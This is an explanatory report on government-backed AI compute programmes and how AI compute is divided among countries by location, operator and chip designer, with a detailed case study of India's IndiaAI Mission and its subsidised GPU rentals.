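# National AI compute programmes and the international distribution of AI capacity

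## What a national AI compute programme is

A national AI compute programme is a government-backed effort to build, buy, subsidise or host AI compute within the country. AI compute means the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of that capacity is in the United States and China, and companies from those two countries have built nearly all of the leading models. Governments elsewhere have responded with money, land, electricity and diplomacy. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 185 state-backed AI projects worldwide as of its last update in August 2026. Fifty-nine per cent of them concern infrastructure, meaning data centres, supercomputers and schemes for sharing access to chips. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than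 in all of 2024.

### Chips, clusters and units of capacity

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nearly everything a computer does with the model is multiplying large tables of them. AI chips, also known as accelerators or graphics processing units (GPUs), do many of these multiplications at once. One chip is still far too slow to build a large model, so engineers network thousands of them into a cluster that works on one task.

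Clusters are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing an enormous body of text or images and adjusting the model's parameters slightly at each step until it predicts well. Inference runs the finished model for users. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, occupies a large cluster for weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results constantly. Inference consists of separate requests, so smaller and older clusters can handle them.

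In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used this difference to classify the world's countries. A "Compute North" country hosts chips suited to training, a "Compute South" country hosts chips better suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" has no public cloud AI compute. Inference has since become more demanding than this scheme might suggest. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) point to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, whose gains relied on using more computation when answering.

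Two units measure how much capacity a country or a site has. One is the H100-equivalent, which compares chips with the H100, released in 2022 by Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. The total for a mixed cluster is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's speed relative to the H100, summed across all types. For example, 100,000 chips that each run 2.3 times as fast as an H100 make 230,000 H100-equivalents. The figure depends on the numerical precision chosen for the comparison, and it ignores memory and networking, which can matter as much as raw speed.

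Builders of very large sites usually measure them in gigawatts instead. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the figure describes how much electricity the site can draw. An H100 uses 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so a gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s. With Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, the same gigawatt would provide about a million H100-equivalents or slightly more, so gigawatts are only a loose guide to computing power. Press releases also use gigawatts, and a campus announced at one gigawatt may have only a small fraction of that connected.

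The systems that count as national AI infrastructure vary enormously in size. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer in mid-2025, has about 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Dale's (2025) survey of national efforts, *Sovereign AI in 2025*. The Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi is planned to reach one gigawatt, well over a hundred times the power that Isambard-AI uses.

### Four forms of programme

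The most familiar form is the state-owned supercomputer. A public body buys the machine, a public research centre runs it, and scientists and companies apply for time on it. Spain's planned 1HealthAI follows this pattern. The Spanish science ministry, the Galician regional government and the EU's joint supercomputing body are funding it, with a total budget of $97.1 million. A public computing centre in Santiago de Compostela will operate it, and companies working on health will get free technical support.

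A government can also subsidise the use of privately owned chips. Companies buy and run the GPUs, and the state pays part of the hourly charge for approved users such as start-ups and universities. India's programme works this way. Public money initially provides more computing time because the government does not have to buy hardware. But the state owns no chips when the subsidy ends, and the companies can then rent them to anybody.

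Much larger sums go into campuses, which are sites with several data centres and a dedicated power supply. A state-backed company builds and runs each campus as a business. Saudi Arabia's $925 billion Public Investment Fund owns one such company, Humain, which Dale reports planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The state funding a campus need not be the host state, the country where a cluster is located. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is backing a one-gigawatt campus in France that would cost €30–50 billion.

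Finally, a government may attract capacity that a foreign company owns outright by offering cheap power, quick permits or the prospect of public contracts. The owner is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Microsoft, for example, invested $3.9 billion in new cloud regions in Indonesia and Malaysia. Whether this counts as a national programme is debatable. CNAS counts only projects with material public investment, which would exclude many foreign-owned sites. But governments compete hard for such sites, and Dale observes that the announcements always present them as contributing to the host country's sovereignty.

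Projects often mix these forms. In Taiwan, for example, the government joined with the US chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn to build a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell chips.

### How "sovereign AI" became a slogan

Most of these programmes are called "sovereign AI". By Dale's account, the idea that a country should have its own AI capabilities, independent of foreign companies and governments, gained ground around 2020, mainly in European debates about data protection and digital sovereignty. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, brought it to a much wider public. He began promoting it on a call with investors in November 2023 and went on to do so in a series of capitals. In London in June 2025, he praised Britain's AI researchers but complained that the country had no AI infrastructure of its own. Dale calls the criticism "somewhat self-serving",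 since whatever Britain built would consist largely of Nvidia's chips. Dale sees the whole campaign as a search for the next wealthy customers after the hyperscalers.

Nvidia had plenty of customers. It reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up 65 per cent, and data centres brought in more than nine-tenths of the last quarter's sales. The slogan also did not depend on Jensen Huang alone. He resigned in November 2026, and Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company raised its growth forecast days later.

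By then other sellers were also using the word "sovereign". Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* lists Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud" and similar products from Microsoft and Google, which rely on encryption and on storing data in a chosen location. Chinese companies use the word too. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments. This consists of Chinese-made language models running on hardware in the customer's own country.

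Whether such a product gives buyers the sovereignty they want depends on which kind they have in mind. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's term "interdependence sovereignty" for a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. In digital policy, this has mostly meant control over data flows. A cloud service that keeps a ministry's files inside the country provides this kind of sovereignty, even if a foreign head office could close the ministry's account at any time.

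Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* also finds that people throughout the debate use "AI sovereignty" loosely. Some mean self-sufficiency, which the brief considers practically impossible, and others mean more influence over the parts of the supply chain and assured access to them. Almost no country is self-sufficient. Dale concludes that China is arguably the only sovereign AI nation, because it has domestic companies at every stage, including the machines that print chips, although the best of those machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which is barred from selling them to China. Researchers who advise governments mostly recommend a more modest goal. CSET uses the term "partial sovereignty", and Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each stage, buys from several suppliers and insists on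 being able to switch between them.

Governments give four main reasons for these programmes, and CNAS notes that they overlap. The first is security, which includes protecting sensitive data and making sure that the armed forces and intelligence services can get advanced AI. The second is the economy, as governments hope for investment, jobs and productivity. The third is language and culture, which governments raise where people find that the leading models serve them poorly. Singapore, for instance, has paid for a family of models that covers eleven Southeast Asian languages. The fourth is autonomy, as governments fear that a foreign government will use their dependence to put pressure on them. Dale traces the recent urgency in Europe to worries that President Trump might use American technology in this way.

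These aims have different requirements. Training a model for a language with a few million speakers takes a modest cluster for a limited time, and developers can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Jobs and investment may come as easily from a Microsoft data centre as from a public one. Autonomy is the hardest aim to achieve because it depends on who could switch the cluster off.

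### Three levels of control

Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. They applied this scheme to nine large public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market, and found that a country's standing depends on which level is considered.

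Territory matters because a state has legal authority over what happens within its borders. It can inspect a data centre, tax it, order it to keep records or cut its power. Lawyers call this the territorial principle. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also considers the less familiar nationality principle, under which a state may command its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A government can therefore have authority over clusters in other countries. The United States and China, for example, both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

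At this level, the company that matters is the operator, which runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. Hawkins and colleagues look at the owner, which can be a different company, as when a cloud company rents a hall from a property firm. The operator's staff hold the passwords and can see how many chips each customer is using. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could use operators to keep records and enforce AI rules. They also caution that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates, and that several governments may have claims on the same building. This caution applies to the host as well.

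The chip vendor's home government works mainly through export controls, which require a licence before a good, technology or service goes to foreigners. These controls are strongest before delivery. A ban on new sales does not stop chips that are already installed, but an order to the operator can affect them the same day. Richardson and colleagues therefore regard authority over operators as a complement to export controls.

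If a French cloud company operated a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s outside Montevideo, Uruguay would have the cluster on its territory, France would have the operator and the United States would have the vendor. Each country would score on exactly one of these three levels. A Uruguayan court that wanted evidence from the servers could send officers to the site. If France sanctioned one of the cluster's customers, the operator could close the account from its head office, without any French official going to Uruguay. The United States could not easily do either, but it could refuse a licence for the next generation of chips, and the cluster would then slowly fall behind.

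If a Uruguayan state company takes over the operation, Uruguay holds two of the three levels, and an American refusal would still hurt, but over years. If an American hyperscaler takes over instead, the building, the chips and the electricity bill stay the same, but the US government gains the power to stop the service immediately. All three cases would look the same on a map of data centres.

The scheme's three levels cover the vendor's nationality but not where the chips are made or who controls the model that runs on them. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from ASML. Uruguay's state company could own every chip in its data centre and still need a foreign developer's permission to run the model its customers want, unless it chose an open-weight model.

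Much of the spending on national programmes rests on a larger claim, that clusters in many states limit what the United States and China can dictate. Supplier states are the countries whose companies provide the chips, cloud services or models, in practice the United States and, to a lesser degree, China. A government with working chips at home could keep its ministries, hospitals and armed forces supplied with AI during a quarrel with a supplier state, and so could more easily refuse that state's demands. If enough governments were in this position, neither power could set the terms for everyone else. The claim holds only to the extent that host states control their clusters at the level where a supplier state would apply pressure, so counting clusters cannot settle it.

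## How AI compute is divided among countries

No public register of AI chips exists, and cloud companies keep their numbers secret. Researchers therefore estimate each country's share from customs records, sales figures, press reports or the services that cloud companies advertise. The United States is far ahead in all the estimates, while China's share ranges from 5 to 15 per cent. The share left for other countries depends on whether researchers assign a cluster to the country where it is located, the home country of the company that operates it or that of the company that designed its chips.

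### Chips by destination

The newest estimate by location is in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's collection of country-level data. Epoch AI, which released a tool for exploring AI chip imports on 27 October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, including Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and every other country with a national programme.

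The method is possible because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Most then cross a border, so customs records show where they go. Epoch AI adds figures for domestic production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of their combined performance, because its companies depend more on weaker chips.

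Customs records do not show who owns a server, and they give the wrong location if the server is later smuggled elsewhere. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Anyone who relied on Malaysia's records alone would place those chips in Malaysia.

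Counting the largest sites avoids relying on customs records but is much cruder. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, from Epoch AI's July 2026 data, that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction, three of them in China. This count mixes working sites with unfinished ones and gives every site the same weight regardless of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

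### Chips by owner

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates total sales, rather than shipments, of the leading chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. By its calculations, the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five.

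This 71 per cent is close to the 72 per cent in the import data only by coincidence. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep abroad, for example in Frankfurt or Singapore, but omits other American owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI. The import figure includes everything in the United States, whoever owns it, and nothing abroad. Since the five companies alone own 71 per cent, American companies together must own more.

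The ownership estimates also have weaknesses. Much of the best research on chip purchases is available only to paying customers, and Epoch AI relies on the part that analysts make public. Ownership also often doesn't show who uses the chips, because most developers of frontier models do not own the ones they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Chinese developers rent chips too, including some outside China, which Epoch AI leaves out of China's total.

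### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 per cent

Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between the 5 per cent in the ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips, and the 10 per cent in the import data. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total, the total was about 20 million and China's 5 per cent was about 1 million. Adding the median estimate raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding the upper estimate instead raises it to about 13 per cent. These figures leave out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, because Epoch AI counted only chips and servers that physically entered China.

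China's measured share of AI compute depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe's future, puts China's current share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese companies use chips that do less work per watt. In the chip data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Huawei's Ascend 910B draws 400 watts to the H100's 700, but has only about 0.35 times its performance. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to comply with export controls, also draws 400 watts but has only about 0.15 times the H100's performance.

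Counting only the power used by the chips themselves, a megawatt could run about 1,430 H100s, 2,500 Ascends or 2,500 H20s. The Ascends would provide only about 875 H100-equivalents of computing power, and the H20s about 375. American companies have widened the gap by buying large numbers of Blackwell chips, which are more efficient than the H100. Together, the two national shares imply that a gigawatt in China provides about 40 per cent as much computing power as a gigawatt elsewhere.

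Gigawatts are useful for planning an electricity grid, while H100-equivalents are a better guide to what a country can train. Both units ignore memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, so it is much more useful for inference than its rating of 0.15 H100-equivalents suggests. An index from November 2026, among the research listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, adds memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ranking of countries by inference capacity might therefore look rather different, and China's share could well be higher.

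The older figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which lists about 500 machines found in public sources. Each had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it started up. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity in March 2025, and it depends on public reporting, which varies between companies. Google says little about where it installs its own AI chips, although these made up most of its 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Information on Chinese machines is also patchy, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds.

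Pilz and colleagues nevertheless considered the overall distribution broadly representative, and it may have been at the time. China's share has since fallen, according to Epoch AI's ownership estimates, but the old figures are still cited. CNAS opens its index of sovereign AI projects by stating that 90 per cent of frontier computing power is in the United States and China, which is the sum of the two countries' shares in the old figures. The import data put their combined share at 82 per cent. The rest of the world has a tenth of AI compute by the first figure and nearly a fifth by the second, but the methods differ too much to interpret the difference as growth in its share.

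### Cloud regions and their operators

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, all then at Oxford, based their census on the GPUs that cloud providers advertise in each "region", a group of data centres sold as one location. They recorded these offers by country and used the best GPUs available in each to classify it as Compute North (training), Compute South (inference) or Compute Desert (none).

This method shows where customers can rent AI chips but not how many there are. A region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. TIME reported that the census could not include quantities because providers treat their GPU numbers as highly confidential, and that it leaves out AI chips other than GPUs. It also excludes private clusters and state supercomputers, since they are not part of the public cloud. A country whose government has built a supercomputer for scientists could therefore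 still be classified as a Compute Desert.

The 2025 follow-up by Hawkins and colleagues, which also recorded the nationality of the cloud company and the chip vendor, found that only about thirty countries hosted any AI compute. Most of these countries depended on American or Chinese cloud companies, and outside China nearly all of the chips came from American vendors, chiefly Nvidia.

This mismatch between companies and territory is common across the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country holds through companies headquartered there and which through activity on its territory. Swiss companies account for nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that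 neither link is enough to show government control.

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and identified each operator's nationality. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects. When the researchers weighted projects by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity, the American share was 48 per cent overall and 56 per cent for AI projects. If the dataset had a value for every project, the average American-operated project would be worth about four times as much as the average of the rest.

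The 48 per cent figure is the best available estimate of American operation of data centres abroad, but it is rough. The data stop in 2024, before Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia announced their largest campuses, and the researchers could not identify the operators of some projects. Investment value is also an imperfect measure of compute, because it includes land, buildings and power equipment, and a company may announce ten years of investment when it has opened only one hall. Most of the projects were not specifically for AI, so the 56 per cent figure may be more accurate for AI compute, though it is based on fewer cases.

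### What governments have announced

The CNAS index counts government projects instead of chips. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives 184 projects in 67 countries, while the index's page, updated two days earlier, gives 185. Both cover projects up to June 2026. In January 2023 CNAS knew of only one. Governments added 41 in the first half of 2026, four-fifths of them for infrastructure. These projects have not yet reduced American dominance of new supply, as the US share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the same half-year.

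Forty per cent of the countries in the index back only one project each, while ten countries account for nearly 40 per cent of all projects. India has the most, with eleven. Investment is much more concentrated than projects. CNAS reports that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of publicly disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. Few other countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars.

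American companies take part in about half of the infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. The true share is probably higher, because many governments have not said which chips they will use, as with Spain's 1HealthAI and a computing centre planned in Cape Town.

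The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. The rise may reflect growing independence, but a government can also buy Nvidia servers through a local dealer without calling Nvidia a partner, and new projects often have not chosen their suppliers. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China being wholly free of American technology in the near term.

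Many national projects also depend on foreign models. A government that wants a model in its own language usually takes an existing open-weight model, called the base model, and trains it further on local text. About 63 of the projects in the index concern models, and 25 disclose their base model. Fourteen of the 25 use Llama, from the American company Meta. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second, according to CNAS. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Projects in five of these countries use Alibaba's Qwen: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan developed its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI.

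Depending on a base model is less risky than depending on a cloud service, because a government that has downloaded the parameters can keep using them whatever the developer does. Even so, some governments prefer to train their own models from scratch, and these now make up about 40 per cent of the model projects. All are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

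### Why announced money is not installed capacity

According to CNAS's notes, the investment totals in the index combine announced plans, signals of government intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The source documents often do not make clear which of these a figure represents. A minister's promise of $10 billion over a decade can therefore add more to the total than a $100 million machine that scientists are already using.

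Even for finished projects, the budget is a poor guide to computing power. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, or up to $885,000 per chip. An H100 costs about $25,000, according to Epoch AI's data. The higher price of Blackwell chips and the cost of servers, networks and buildings explain part of the gap, but the budget must also cover much besides computing hardware. France spent €25 million to add a section with 112 AMD chips to a public supercomputer in Montpellier. Each counts as one operational infrastructure project, although the Abu Dhabi system has more than eighty times as much computing power.

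An announced cluster needs financing, a site, permits, a grid connection, chips and, in some cases, an American export licence before it can operate, and a delay at any of these steps holds up the rest. Europe 2031 compiled a database of existing and announced AI data centres in Europe and projects about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. About nine-tenths of the capacity projected for 2031 would therefore be added after 2026. The forecast assumes that companies and governments will complete most of what they have announced, though Europe 2031 acknowledges that some of the data centres may never be built.

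Delays reduce a country's share of the world's AI compute because the total is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the end of 2025, a cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 1 per cent of the total. If growth continued at that rate, the same cluster would be 0.3 per cent a year later. Finishing the cluster a year late would therefore reduce its share about as much as cutting its size by two-thirds. A country has to keep buying chips to maintain its share, which a programme with a one-off budget cannot do.

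### One forecast at three levels

Europe 2031 forecasts that global AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. It assumes that growth will slow sharply, mainly because of a shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031. If half of their output went into AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts over the period, so the forecast is within what the factories could produce.

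In the default scenario, China has about 15 per cent of the total in 2031, Europe about 5 per cent and other countries about 11 per cent. The United States has the remainder, about 69 per cent. The shares are measured differently, as Europe's comes from a list of sites in Europe, whoever owns them, while China's starts from Epoch AI's data on what Chinese companies own. The figure for other countries draws on announcements, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and three projects in India totalling 5 gigawatts. All four shares are based on gigawatts, which makes China's look larger than it would in H100-equivalents, as with today's figures.

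The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. The first row treats all four shares as referring to location. The second row assumes that American companies operate all the capacity in the United States and 48 per cent of the capacity in Europe and other countries, the share by investment value that Richardson and colleagues found. It also assumes that Chinese companies operate all the capacity in China and none elsewhere. The last row assumes that China uses only Chinese chips and everyone else uses only American ones.

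| Share of world AI compute in 2031 | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location of the cluster | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| By nationality of the operator | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| By nationality of the chip designer | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The 77 per cent is the original 69 plus 7.7, which is 48 per cent of 16. Other reasonable assumptions do not change it much. Using the 56 per cent for AI projects instead of 48 would raise it to 78, and using the 18 per cent that Richardson and colleagues found by number of projects would lower it to 72. But a figure from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2031, especially if the campuses that governments are now planning go to local operators.

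The last row is more simplified than the others. Chinese companies already own many Nvidia chips, and if they still did in 2031, the American share would be above 85 per cent. Exports of Huawei chips would lower the share, for instance to about 82 per cent if Huawei supplied a fifth of the chips in Europe and other countries. South Korea, Japan and Europe also have companies that design AI chips, and any market share they gained would reduce the American share further.

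Europe 2031 also describes a future in which Europe triples its share to 15 per cent. Chip factories are already working close to full capacity, so Europe would gain chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The US share by location would fall by about nine points, to 60 per cent, and China's by about 1.5 points. If American companies still operated 48 per cent of the compute outside the US and China, their share would fall only from 77 to about 73 per cent. If European companies operated all of the added capacity, the American companies' share would fall to about 68 per cent. The share of chips with American designs would rise slightly, to between 86 and 87 per cent, because the only loss of non-American chips in this example would be in China.

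## India's subsidised access to privately owned chips

India has the most projects in the CNAS index. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is based on subsidised rental of privately owned chips. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), then about $1.25 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs*, 44 per cent of this, or Rs 4,563 crore, was for compute over five years. The rest was for six other areas, including datasets, start-up finance and AI safety.

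### How bidding set the prices

In August 2024 the IT ministry invited companies to offer AI chips by the hour. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical review, according to the government announcement *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The ten included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, a data centre company backed by the Hiranandani Group.

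Each company quoted an hourly price for each type of chip it offered. The lowest bid, known as L1, became the programme's price for that type, and other bidders could supply it only if they matched that price. These prices were often far below market rates. The Press Information Bureau's price table lists a lowest bid of Rs 170 an hour for one version of the H100, against a market price of Rs 480. The H200, a later chip with more memory, was cheaper at Rs 140 because another company had bid more aggressively for it.

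Some of the official discounts are less impressive than they look. The table shows an 88 per cent discount for a set of eight H100s, but that discount is calculated from a market price of about Rs 1,400 per chip, nearly three times the market price listed for a single H100 of the same version.

The ten companies initially offered 18,693 chips, of which 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were H200s. The rest included chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon. The announcement lists 7,200 AMD chips, but adding these to the H100s and H200s gives 21,576, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Not every company was willing to match the lowest bids, and by March 2025 only 14,517 chips were on offer at these "L1" prices, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply to parliament, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).

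The ministry then invited new bids every quarter, at or below the existing prices. The total reached 38,231 chips by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). A later or broader table from IndiaAI, the government body that runs the mission, lists 45,081 chips, including 8,192 Nvidia B200s, from the Blackwell generation, and 5,548 of Google's own AI chips. If each B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, the whole list is equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 0.25 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

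These totals count chips that companies have agreed to supply, which take longer to install. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that in 2025 the companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved in the first two rounds.

### Who can apply and what they pay

Applicants use an online portal, which opened in March 2025. They log in with a government digital identity and upload proof of eligibility. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible* sets out the criteria. For example, a researcher can qualify with 150 citations or with five papers each cited at least five times. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either Rs 5 million in annual revenue or Rs 10 million in funding.

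After registering, the applicant submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour), which is enough to run eight chips for 26 days. A committee reviews larger requests. It accepts them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month, so someone who applies on the 1st waits about forty days. Successful applicants must start within 30 days and pay the chip owner whatever the subsidy does not cover.

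The standard subsidy is 40 per cent. At the average L1 price of about Rs 115 an hour, the user would pay about Rs 69, close to the Rs 65 the government usually advertises. That average includes many weaker chips, but an H100 at Rs 140 would still cost the user only Rs 84, about a dollar or less.

Reports conflict on the size of the subsidy for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the state covers all their computing costs. A Press Information Bureau note from February 2026 gives a limit of 25 per cent.

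### Models, projects and a stake in Sarvam

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours of subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to a reply to parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It had also selected 20 proposals to build foundation models. The developers keep the intellectual property, and several had already launched models, including a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI.

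The best-known developer is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru that has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger model is big for a national project, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 27 times its size. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that Yotta received 4,096 H100s for Sarvam's language model in May 2025.

The government also plans to take a small stake in Sarvam. In return for subsidised compute, the company issued it compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that these would probably convert into 1 to 2 per cent of the company during a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $15–30 million. Taxpayers would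 share in any success, but 2 per cent is far too little for the government to control what Sarvam does with its models.

The mission is now acquiring some hardware of its own. The government has ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second, for a state data centre in Delhi. The machine would match about 1,100 H100s if its speed is quoted at the precision common in training, and fewer if it is quoted at a lower precision.

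### How much of the capacity is in use

38,000 chips running continuously for a year would provide about 333 million GPU-hours (38,000 × 8,760). The 9.318 million hours sanctioned by August 2026 equal 2.8 per cent of that, or about 1,060 chips running for a year. Those hours accumulated over about seventeen months, so the average rate was lower.

This does not show that 97 per cent of the chips stood idle, because their owners can rent them to other customers and some chips on the list may not have been installed. It also does not show how many of the sanctioned hours people used.

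The 9.318 million hours probably also exclude the largest users. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s alone would reach that total in 95 days if they ran continuously. The reply to parliament listed the foundation models separately from the 237 projects, so the government may have counted their hours separately too.

The money allocated also suggests much heavier use. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the total subsidy at about Rs 1,326 crore in May 2026. Even if the state paid the full average price of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, this would cover about 115 million GPU-hours, twelve times the number reported to parliament and about 35 per cent of a year's capacity. A partial subsidy would cover more hours. Some of the money may go to storage and networking, and some allocations may last more than a year, but neither seems likely to explain a twelvefold gap.

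An independent estimate is similar. *Democratising Compute in India* (Takshashila Institution, February 2026) estimated that 15,114 of about 40,000 chips, or 38 per cent, were in use, with just over 300 users. Actual utilisation is therefore probably nearer a third than 3 per cent, which would still leave most of the listed chips without a subsidised user.

### Weak demand and the five-year purchase terms

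"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior government official acknowledged in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The successful bidders had asked for permission to sell computing time worldwide, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, which would have to be higher than the L1 prices.

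The ministry has also changed the terms of its latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of computing time from the winning companies, then distribute the hours as people apply. The state will therefore pay for any time that goes unused, a loss that until now has fallen mainly on the chips' owners.

Buying all the time on 10,000 chips for five years, or 438 million GPU-hours, would cost about Rs 5,040 crore at the average L1 price. That is more than the mission's original compute budget for all its rounds. The government could reduce the bill by buying only part of the time or choosing cheaper chips, but it would still be fixing a price for five years when the cost of computing usually falls.

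Takshashila blames the approval process for at least some of the weak uptake. It proposes vouchers that users could spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, provided they publish the resulting models and datasets. A start-up could then begin work immediately. But the publication requirement might deter companies that want to keep their models private, and vouchers spent with Amazon or Microsoft would send public money to American operators.

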